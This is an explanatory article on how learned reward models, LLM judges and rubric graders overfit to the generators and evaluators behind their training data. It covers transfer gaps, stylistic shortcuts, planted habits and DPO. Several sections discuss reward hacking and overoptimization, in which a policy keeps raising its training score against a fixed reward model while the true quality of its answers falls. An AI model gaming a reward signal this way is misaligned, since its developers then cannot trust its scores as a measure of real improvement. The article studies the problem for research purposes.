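# How learned reward models and rubrics overfit to the generators and evaluators they were trained with

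## What is a generator-evaluator pair, and what does it mean to overfit to one?

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to make its answers helpful, correct and safe. This requires a measure of how good an answer is. A program can check the answer to a sum, but nobody can write a formula for how well an answer explains a contract in plain words, so developers learn the measure from examples. They collect answers, have somebody mark the better ones, and train another model to predict the marks. The intuition, Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

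A reward model learns from a narrow set of answers, written by particular language models and scored by particular people or models. If the better answers in that set share some other trait, such as a cheerful opening line that one of the language models often uses, the reward model can learn to reward that trait instead of quality. It will then judge new answers from the same source well and answers from elsewhere less well.

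### The parts and how they fit together

The *generator* is the model that writes the answers. The *evaluator* judges them, and can be a human, a language model prompted to judge, or a model trained to judge. For each prompt, the developers draw two or more answers from one or more generators, and the evaluator picks the better one. The result is a *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The label only compares the two answers with each other. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound.

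Developers use many such pairs to train a *scorer*, meaning any learned component that rates answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes two uses for it. A generator can write several candidate answers to a live question, and the scorer can filter out the weak ones. Developers can also freeze the scorer and use reinforcement learning to adjust a generator until its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps the generator close to the model it started from. A generator trained this way is called a *policy*.

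Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate scorer. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so any quirks in the pairs affect the policy directly.

A *generator-evaluator pair* is the model or models that wrote the answers in a scorer's training data, together with the source of the verdicts on those answers. Human verdicts are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000 and notes that many teams new to the method turn to verdicts from AI models. For those teams, both members of the pair are language models, each with its own tendencies.

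### The Bradley-Terry reward model

The most common scorer is a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data hold only comparisons, so developers need a rule that links two scores to one verdict. They take it from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons:

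$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The probability that the evaluator prefers the chosen answer depends only on its score minus the rejected answer's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

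Training then minimises the loss that Lambert derives from this rule, $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, averaged over the data. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two.

The loss doesn't depend on why the scores differ. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every chosen answer in the training set uses bullet points and no rejected answer does. A reward model that adds three points for bullets and ignores everything else would assign 95% probability to the correct verdict on every pair. Its loss would be about 0.05, leaving almost nothing to correct in training. Bullets here are a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to measure. If they are also a habit of one generator, they are a *generator artifact*.

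### Judges, verifiers and rubric generators

A *judge* is a language model that reads answers and states its verdict in text. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case, in which the judge takes a question and two answers and gives a verdict, optionally after an explanation. Developers can prompt a capable model to act as a judge or fine-tune a smaller one. The common fine-tuning recipes collect sample explanations from a teacher model and sort them by whether they reach the correct verdict. The judge can therefore learn the teacher's way of reasoning even when the correct verdicts come from an answer key.

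A *verifier* predicts whether an answer is correct without comparing it to another answer. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions labelled right or wrong and predicts that label at every token. A process reward model learns from labels on single reasoning steps. These names are easy to confuse, and Lambert notes that a model trained with the loss above on pairs of one right and one wrong solution is still a Bradley-Terry model. Labels from an answer key add little bias of their own because they don't depend on writing style, but the solutions still come from particular generators that make particular kinds of mistake.

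A *rubric generator* writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a judge grades the answer against each. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting reward as

$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the grade on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Such a system can have two learned parts. *CDRRM* (2026), for instance, trains a rubric generator on a teacher model's rubrics and then a separate judge on justifications that follow from the rubrics. The judge that applies a rubric need not be the one that helped to train its writer, so a change of evaluator can happen inside the scorer itself. Errors in the list matter too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a missing requirement or an irrelevant criterion can make the final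 reward misleading even when the written feedback is fluent.

### Where the quirks come from

Generators have habits, such as adding headings to their answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) treats a habit as a feature, meaning a property that an answer either has or lacks. It lists correctness, safety and helpfulness among the features a policy should learn to prefer, and formatting, length and style markers among those it should be indifferent to. A habit does harm only when it correlates with the verdict. If one model writes both answers in every pair and puts headings on good and bad answers alike, the scorer can't use headings to predict which answer was chosen. Habits can start to correlate with the verdict when the chosen answers come mostly from one source and the rejected answers from another.

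*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a clear example, using image captions instead of chat answers. The experimenters trained two scorers, each with two billion parameters, using the same recipe and changing only the caption pairs. For the first scorer, the policy wrote the chosen caption, and the rejected caption was the same text with an error inserted. This scorer reached .689 on Multimodal RewardBench, a public test of reward models for images and text. For the second scorer, the chosen caption always came from a human and the rejected one always came from the policy. This scorer reached .360, which is below chance. It had learned to tell human authors from models, and on a benchmark where models wrote both answers, this led it to prefer the worse answer more often than the better one. When the experimenters used it to pick among captions, it chose hallucinated ones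 more often than random choice did in all four settings they tried (rates of .414 to .432, against .370 to .406).

Evaluators' biases get into the labels they produce. Lambert lists several that affect preference data: undue weight on how an answer begins, a liking for long answers and certain formatting, and sycophancy, which is a preference for answers that agree with or flatter the user. Singh and colleagues add that language models used as judges are also influenced by the order of the two answers. A scorer that reproduces such a bias has learned its labels correctly. New test pairs labeled by the same evaluator will not expose the fault, because their labels contain the same bias.

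The evaluator and generator can also be the same model, or two models from one family that share training data and style. Curci and colleagues list similarity between judge and generator, along with length and formatting, among the superficial factors that sway a judge. Similarity is a property of the pair. An evaluator's bias toward long answers carries over from one generator to another, but a bias toward its own family's phrasing has no effect when the answers come from unrelated models.

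One precaution against biases shared by related models is to use an outside judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a policy trained against a rubric. Its rubric score would rise whether it had improved or had merely learned "the referee's quirks". The researchers therefore re-scored its answers with two judges that used no rubric, one of them from a different model family than the judge used in training. This guards against preferences specific to one model family, but it cannot remove preferences that most judges share, such as one for longer answers.

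### The cross-pair table

To test whether a scorer has overfitted to a generator, an experimenter trains several scorers that differ only in which generator's answers they trained on, then tests each scorer on answers from every generator. The results form a cross-pair table. The figures below are invented for illustration and show the percentage of test pairs in which the scorer ranks the right answer higher, so random guessing would score 50%.

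| | Judging generator A's answers | Judging generator B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A (trained on A's answers) | 85% | 70% |
| Scorer B (trained on B's answers) | not measured | 80% |

Scorer A loses 15 points when it moves from generator A to generator B. It would be a mistake to put all 15 down to overfitting. Scorer B trained on generator B's own answers and still reaches only 80%, which is 5 points below what scorer A manages on home ground. Those 5 points reflect that B is harder to judge, perhaps because its mistakes are better hidden. The other 10 points, from 80% down to 70%, are what scorer A loses by having trained on a different generator. They are the *transfer gap*:

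$$\underbrace{85 - 70}_{\text{whole drop: } 15} \;=\; \underbrace{85 - 80}_{\text{B is harder: } 5} \;+\; \underbrace{80 - 70}_{\text{transfer gap: } 10}$$

Singh and colleagues use the same two quantities. They write $\mathrm{Acc}_e(J_t)$ for the accuracy of a judge trained on answers from source $t$ and tested on answers from source $e$. Their two sources are a group of older, weaker generators and a group of newer, stronger ones. FutureProof is the total change in accuracy when a judge trained on the weak group is tested on the strong group rather than the weak one, and it would be −15 here. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on the strong group by retraining on it. This is the transfer gap, and it would be +10. On their mathematics problems, the gap was positive for every judge they trained. The empty cell in the table would give the gap from B to A, which need not equal the gap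 from A to B.

The split into 5 and 10 points holds only if both scorers had the same base model, prompts, evaluator and amount of training data. Suppose scorer B had fewer training pairs and could have reached 83% with a full set. The true transfer gap would then be 13 points, and generator B's outputs would be only 2 points harder to judge. The 10-point gap also has a standard error of about 2 points with 1,000 test pairs in each cell, if the two measurements are independent. With 100 pairs in each cell, the standard error is about 6 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

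A transfer gap also does not show what the scorer learned. Scorer A may have come to rely on A's heading style, or it may have become good at spotting the mistakes A tends to make, which is real knowledge about quality but of little use on B. Experimental design can help narrow this down. Singh and colleagues built each pair from one correct and one incorrect answer by the same generator, so their judges could not gain by telling generators apart, and the gaps they measured must have some other source.

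The same table works for evaluators if the answers stay fixed. The rows are then the evaluators that supplied the training verdicts, and the columns are the evaluators that apply the scorer or label the test. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fills in one row. It trained a bank of rubrics with a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then froze the bank and had four other judges apply it. The bank averaged 80.6 over all five judges, against 57.4 for a plain baseline, and beat the other rubric sources with every judge. This is good evidence that the rubrics remain useful with other judges, but measuring a transfer gap would require a second bank trained with one of those judges.

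Changing the evaluator also makes results harder to interpret, because the evaluator often decides what counts as correct. If one judge supplies the training labels and another the test labels, accuracy may drop only because the two judges disagree. An answer key or careful human labels can show which judge is more accurate.

A scorer has overfit to its generator-evaluator pair when changing the generator or evaluator makes it less accurate than a scorer trained on the new pair and tested against the same standard.

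### Overfitting, overoptimization and general bias

In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones of the same kind. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this for individual preference pairs. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair appearing in 20. For each pair, they then calculated how much higher the average probability of a correct verdict was among the 20 reward models trained on it than among the 5 that were not. A large difference means that the reward models had memorised the pair.

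Fresh pairs of answers from the same generators, labelled by the same evaluator, are enough to expose memorisation but not overfitting to the generator-evaluator pair, because the new answers share the old ones' habits and the new labels share the old ones' biases. Lambert reports that developers usually train a reward model on only one pass over the data. He also describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and averaged the resulting comparisons together, because the comparisons were so similar that treating them separately made the reward model overfit. Both steps address memorisation, but neither removes a shortcut that holds throughout the dataset.

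The two problems can still occur together. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models associated the style of particular language models with user preference, and memorised the cases in which that association failed. Separately, Singh and colleagues found that their judges mostly did worse on questions they hadn't been trained on, even when the answers came from the same generators. A cross-pair table must therefore use the same questions in every column, or the effect of changing the questions will mix with the effect of changing the pair.

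In *overoptimization*, a policy trains against a fixed reward model and its score keeps rising, while the true quality of its answers rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is an early quantitative study of the effect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for policies trained against rubrics, where the training score kept rising after the score on a separate gold standard had begun to fall.

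This can happen to a reward model even when the sources of its data don't change. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split one preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer showed up on the second. Because both halves came from the same dataset, a difference in generators or evaluators is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the policy had found errors specific to the reward model it was trained against.

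Overoptimization is connected to overfitting to a pair because a policy changes as it trains. After enough updates, it is in effect a new generator whose answers the reward model never trained on, so a transfer gap can appear during a run. This is one argument for collecting preference pairs from the current policy or closely related models, which Lambert describes as an important assumption in data collection. If developers also retrain the scorer on the policy's new answers, the two may *co-adapt*, fitting each other better than they fit the task.

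The link also limits what a cross-pair table can predict, because the table measures accuracy on fixed answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges trained to give a bare verdict with judges trained to reason first. The reasoning judges came from the pipeline that was stronger on fixed data, yet policies trained against the bare-verdict judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The evidence is moderate, because only five of the eight differences were clearly above zero and the gold standard was itself a learned model. Still, the most accurate scorer in a table may not be the best one to train against.

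General biases are preferences that a scorer shows regardless of which generator produced the answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on length, and on whether an answer complied with the request, when scoring unseen pairs. A preference for length produces no transfer gap if it lowers every scorer's results by the same few points on every generator.

A length bias can also be specific to a pair. Suppose generator A's better answers tend to be longer, while generator B's good and bad answers have the same length. Scorer A learns to reward length and loses accuracy on B's answers. Scorer B doesn't learn this bias, because length doesn't predict quality in the answers it was trained on. The bias then shows up as a transfer gap and is part of scorer A's overfitting to generator A. A bias is general only if scorers trained on other generators have it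 too, so examining a single scorer can't show whether it is.

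## How can a scorer learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is?

The image-caption scorer learned to tell human writers from models because one source had written every chosen caption and the other had written every rejected one. The same can happen when both sources are language models, because a scorer can do well on the training data by recognising the author.

### Labelling answers by author

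Developers sometimes deliberately build datasets in which the preferred answer always comes from the same model, because they are cheap to make. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired each answer from a small model with one from an even smaller model of the same family and labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, so nobody had to read the answers. The paper adapted the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, in which GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000.

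The *delta learning hypothesis* holds that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither answer is better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way. The difference between the two, the "delta", shows the model a direction for improvement, and the model can move further in that direction than the chosen answer did. Plain imitation doesn't have this effect. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate answers from weaker models, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. When they instead used DPO to make it prefer those same answers over still weaker ones, the average rose from 63.9 to 64.5.

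Model size is only a rough guide to which answer is better. Geng and colleagues' best dataset always labels the larger model's answer as better, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels. If GPT-4o's verdicts measured quality perfectly, a scorer that reproduced them would match 80.5% of the labels, while a scorer that always recognised the larger model would match all of them. On the other 19.5% of pairs, favouring the larger model's answer would lower the training loss even though that answer is worse.

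### How well one habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues put a number on this for a single habit, such as using headings. Write $f(y) = 1$ if answer $y$ has the habit and $f(y) = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's answers. Now try to guess which answer in a pair is the chosen one by looking only at headings. If just one answer has them, pick that one. If both or neither have them, toss a coin. The accuracy of this rule is

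$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

Their Proposition 1 states that, for a fixed pair of generators,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

To derive the formula, let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has headings, $b$ the share in which only the rejected answer has them, and $d$ the share in which both do. The coin toss decides the remaining $1 - a - b$ of pairs, so the accuracy is $a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)$, or $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$. Since $p_c = a + d$ and $p_r = b + d$, $a - b$ equals $p_c - p_r$. If the rejected model uses headings more often, the guesser reverses the rule and picks the answer without them, which is why the formula has an absolute value.

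Suppose the chosen model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%. If each model's use of headings is independent of the other's, only the chosen answer has headings in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), only the rejected answer has them in 6% (0.2 × 0.3), and 38% are ties. A rule that picks the answer with headings and guesses on ties is then right in 75% of pairs, the 56% plus half of the ties.

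Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the derivation above doesn't use it. This matters because two answers to the same prompt are rarely independent across a whole dataset. Both models tend to use headings in a step-by-step guide, for example, and neither does in a poem. In the extreme case, the rejected model uses headings only where the chosen model does too. The chosen answer alone then has headings in 50% of pairs, and the other 50% are ties, so the rule is again right 75% of the time.

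Several habits together identify the author more reliably than one does. Suppose three independent habits each appear in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's. Given one answer from each, a guesser who attributes the answer with more of these habits to the first model is right about 90% of the time. Two models from different training runs usually differ in many small ways, so recognising the author can be easy even when no single habit is conclusive.

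Proposition 1 gives the accuracy a scorer could get from a habit in the data, but it does not establish whether a scorer uses that habit.

### Habits that cancel on average

A check of the whole dataset can miss a shortcut. Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems and half are requests for letters. On mathematics, the chosen model numbers its steps in 90% of answers and the rejected model in 10%. On letters, the figures are reversed. Over the whole dataset, each model uses numbering in half of its answers, so Proposition 1 gives an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But within each half of the dataset, numbering predicts the label 90% of the time.

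The corollary that Curci and colleagues derive covers this case. The same identity holds inside any group of prompts $D$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f \mid D = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c(D) - p_r(D) \rvert$$

where $p_c(D)$ and $p_r(D)$ are the two models' rates on those prompts alone. A reward model reads the prompt along with the answer, so it can learn to favour numbering in mathematics and to penalise it in letters. Such habits are plausible because some markers belong to one kind of task. Models often wrap the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box command or put it after a row of hash signs, and they have no reason to do either in a letter.

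Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't shrink the gap between $p_c$ and $p_r$, because the gap is a property of the models. In the 80% and 30% example, headings would predict the label 75% of the time, give or take 3 points in a sample of 100 pairs and 0.3 points in a sample of 10,000. The larger dataset only makes the shortcut a more dependable feature of the training data. Shrinking the gap requires changing which model writes which answers, for instance by using a pool of generators in which the same model writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others.

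### Why training favours the shortcut

Real quality also predicts the label in these datasets, so it isn't obvious that a scorer would rely on the author instead. One reason lies in how training changes a reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of one training step on the score of an answer the model hasn't seen. In the simplest case, the language model inside the reward model stays frozen and only the final layer learns. A step on prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$ then changes the score of a new answer $\bar{y}$ to prompt $\bar{x}$ by

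$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta \, g \, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle, \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x, y_r) - r(x, y_c)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer as a list of numbers, $\eta$ is the step size, and the angle brackets measure how closely two representations align. The new answer's score rises if its representation aligns more closely with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's.

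Razin and colleagues use this formula to compare two kinds of reward model, but it also helps explain shortcuts. The differences $h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}$ add up over many training steps. If every chosen answer has a heading and no rejected answer does, part of the difference is the same in every pair, and the total for that part grows with each step. The features that make one explanation of a contract better than another have much less in common with those that make one proof better than another, so they add up more slowly.

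The factor $g$ then makes it harder to learn anything else. As in the earlier bullet-point example, when headings alone give the preferred answer a three-point lead, $g$ falls from 0.5 at equal scores to about 0.05, so the scorer learns little about quality from that pair.

DPO is more exposed to differences in wording. A policy trained with DPO is also an *implicit reward model*, because the training assigns each answer the score

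$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made the policy more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues show that a training step on such a model depends on the particular tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answers. Where a new answer shares tokens with the chosen one, its score tends to rise. Where it says the same thing in different tokens, its score can fall. For the special case of one-token answers and frozen representations, they prove that an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on answers whose tokens were absent from training.

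One experiment used prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected answers disagreement. Ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the experimenters paraphrased the answers, the ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. The implicit models had learned to reward particular phrases, which led them to rank almost all the paraphrased pairs backwards.

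On realistic data the difference was smaller. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat answers, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On held-out answers, the ordinary reward models averaged 75.2% and the implicit ones 64.6%. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated those answers, the averages fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, averaging 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the ordinary ones.

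Changing the generator is similar to paraphrasing an answer, since two models can give the same advice in different words. These results therefore suggest that a shortcut based on a generator's wording affects DPO more than an ordinary reward model. Ordinary reward models are still vulnerable, since they also lost almost 9 points on reworded chat answers, and the update formula shows that they can learn any habit that the language model represents internally.

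### Planted habits

The cleanest evidence that training can pick up such habits comes from an experiment that planted one in the data. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in a set of 700,000 preference pairs. On this data, they trained a reward model that reads both answers and predicts which is better. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a language model, added the same opening to a random share of them, and had the reward model pick the best. It picked answers with the planted opening more often than did a second reward model, trained on extra pairs designed to break the link between the opening and being chosen.

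The planted habit was weak by the measure of Proposition 1. If the opening was otherwise absent, its rates were 10% and 0%, which gives an accuracy of 55%. But whenever it appeared in a pair, it identified the chosen answer, so a reward model could reduce its loss by learning it. A habit can therefore influence a scorer even if most answers lack it.

Liu and colleagues also explain why the problem may not be visible in the data. In the extreme case where quality and a stylistic habit rise and fall together perfectly, labels based on quality alone and labels based partly on the habit produce the same dataset, so no training method can tell them apart from the pairs alone. A solution has to change the pairs or how training uses them. Liu and colleagues add answers from other prompts, while Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to pairs whose verdict shifts when an answer's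 style changes but its meaning doesn't.

A habit planted in DPO training data had a far larger effect. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on pairs with controlled numbers of headings. When the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected ones two, the trained model averaged 81.1 headings per answer, turning almost every word into one. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, so that headings carried no information about the label, the average was 6.1, close to the original, as the reasoning behind Proposition 1 would suggest.

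Geng and colleagues trained for more headings and present the result as support for delta learning, because the model used far more than the three headings in the chosen answers. But the DPO loss is the same whether developers wanted more headings or never noticed them, so a model can exaggerate an accidental difference too. The experiment is artificial because the chosen answers always had the extra heading, whereas real models differ less consistently.

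*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure with flattery. If most of the chosen answers in training flatter the user, a reward model can fail to rank good answers above bad ones when the good answers don't flatter.

### Experiments with real pairs of models

Curci and colleagues looked for the effect in data that nobody had tampered with. They started from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, with answers written by many models and judged by a language model. They kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with those of two models from one family, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They built five such datasets from different pairs and used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, though not every model on every pair.

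Length turned out to be a strong clue for some pairs and useless for others:

| Source of the answers | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool with a judge | 55.3% | +64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | +510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | +524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | +723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

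Always guessing the longer answer would match more than 80% of the labels for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The OLMo pairs have no such length shortcut, but models trained on them also did poorly, so length can't be the whole explanation. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length, which reduces the advantage of long answers.

To look for other clues, they recorded 11 style features in answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The features included bold text, bullet points, hash signs before the final answer and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. They then tested whether a simple classifier (logistic regression) could tell chosen from rejected answers using only these features. They ran it on one of the OLMo pairs and on a pair they selected to show how extreme the problem can get.

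The classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on one pair and 100% on the extreme pair, where it identified the author perfectly from style alone. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, with ties counting half. For a single yes-or-no habit, it equals the number in Proposition 1, so 83% corresponds to one habit with a gap of 66 percentage points between the two models.

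These figures show that the shortcut exists in the data, at least for mathematics. The classifier may overstate it for the whole dataset, because mathematical notation has unusually many markers. Curci and colleagues argue that these markers are not part of the expected answer format, because a marker the task required would appear in chosen and rejected answers alike and so couldn't separate them. That argument holds only if both models follow the format. If the smaller model often omits a required marker, the marker also reflects a real difference in quality.

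The training runs give less direct evidence. During DPO, the experimenters tracked how often the policy's implicit score was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. This accuracy was about 27% higher on single-pair data than on the original pool. The single-pair labels were easier to predict, but the policies trained on them did worse on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning the policy improved its training score without getting better at the tasks.

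However, labels can be easier to learn for reasons other than shortcuts. Curci and colleagues reason that the quality difference between chosen and rejected answers is the same in both settings, but they kept only the prompts fixed. Answers from a model with 4 billion parameters may beat those from one with 0.6 billion more clearly and more often than the original chosen answers beat the rejected ones. The judge's verdicts may also have been noisier than labels based on model size.

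The benchmark scores are the strongest evidence that something is wrong with single-pair data. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original dataset raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training it on single-pair data produced a mean change of −0.14 points across the five pairs, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. Six other models were trained on either the original dataset or the Qwen3 4B over 0.6B pair and tested on seven benchmarks. The original dataset produced gains of 0.52 to 3.83 points, while the single pair produced changes from −2.99 to +1.64. The original dataset did better than that pair for every model, although two of the other pairs did slightly better than the original for Mistral 7B.

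The scores don't follow the measured shortcuts, though. The two Qwen pairs were the only ones that improved OLMo 2 1B, whereas the Qwen and Gemma pairs should have been the worst for it if length were the cause. One of the OLMo pairs lowered its score most, despite a median length difference of zero. Curci and colleagues measured style on only two pairs, so we can't check whether differences in style would better explain how the pairs ranked.

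The comparison also changes several things at once, because the original dataset differs from the single-pair ones in its number of generators, its use of a judge and the quality of its answers. Learning rates that suited the original dataset often damaged models trained on single-pair data, so the experimenters later tried lower rates on that data. The first comparisons used the same set of rates for both, so some of their single-pair results might have improved with a lower rate.

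### Single pairs that worked

Geng and colleagues got good results from a single pair of generators, even though the label in their data also matched the author perfectly. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, against 63.0 for the official model, which was trained with many strong generators and GPT-4o as judge. OLMo-2-7B-SFT scored 55.0 when trained on the same pair, against 54.8 when trained on its own preference dataset.

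The choice of pair accounts for some of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues' other pairs also improved Tülu but fell short of the official 63.0, with 61.1 for Llama 3.2 3B over 1B and 59.3 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B. Curci and colleagues didn't test Geng and colleagues' best pair, and most of their results are averages over several pairs. Perhaps only an unusually good pair matches a pool with a judge.

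Single pairs have helped with reasoning too. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to prefer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model over those from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. The result was similar to training on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, sorted into right and wrong. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best single pair raised Qwen3-8B's scores by about 4.7 points on reasoning benchmarks and 3.0 points on search tasks.

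Geng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why errors in the labels might do little harm. They study a simple linear classifier that learns from the difference between two imperfect teachers. On average, this difference points toward the truth whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other. The teachers' errors could still reinforce the student's own, but this rarely happens with many dimensions, because unrelated errors are almost perpendicular. Curci and colleagues object that a generator's habits push in the same direction across the whole dataset, so they don't behave like unrelated errors. The theorem allows for harmful teacher pairs, and the disagreement is over how common they are among real language models.

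One result is evidence against shortcuts being the main problem, at least for a good pair of models. When Geng and colleagues replaced the size rule with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers, the Tülu average fell from 63.4 to 62.9. The new labels reversed 19.5% of the pairs, which weakened the link between author and label. If the reversals were unrelated to style, a stylistic habit that predicted 75% of the old labels would predict about 65% of the new ones. Most of the link survived, so weakening it further might have improved the average.

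No experiment has yet removed a generator's habits from single-pair data while keeping the difference in quality. Curci and colleagues consider this impractical for a large and varied dataset, because the habits that matter differ between domains and nobody can list them in advance. Without such an experiment, the claim that the shortcut caused the low scores remains an inference from its presence. That inference also rests on trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. Proposition 1 holds at any scale, but the gaps between generators and the tendency to exploit them could differ in larger models.

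Curci and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, without separate reward models, so they measured the shortcut's effect only through benchmark scores. Those scores don't reliably show what a policy learned from its labels. Lee and colleagues found that DPO slightly improved mathematics scores even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. In Sun and colleagues' search tasks, every chosen answer followed the required format and some rejected answers didn't, yet DPO lowered the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. To find out whether a scorer has learned to identify the author instead of judging quality, an experimenter would have to test it on pairs in which the favoured author wrote the worse answer.

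## Do reward models trained on real preference data recognise particular generators?

If a reward model has learned to favour certain generators, it should make more mistakes on pairs in which a favoured generator wrote the worse answer. Verhoeven and colleagues examined such pairs in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from 21 language models.

### Counterfactual memorisation

The first section described their measure of memorisation. They call it *counterfactual memorisation*, and for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to prompt $x$ it is

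$$\mathrm{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{pair in training}\big]}_{\text{training memorisation}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{test generalisation}}$$

Suppose the reward models that trained on a pair give the correct verdict an average probability of 90%, and those that didn't give it 85%. The difference is only 5 points, so the models could learn nearly everything they needed for this pair from other pairs. If the models that didn't train on the pair give the correct verdict 30% instead, the difference is 60 points, and the models that did train on it get it right mostly for that reason. A difference near zero is ambiguous because both averages could be high or both low, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

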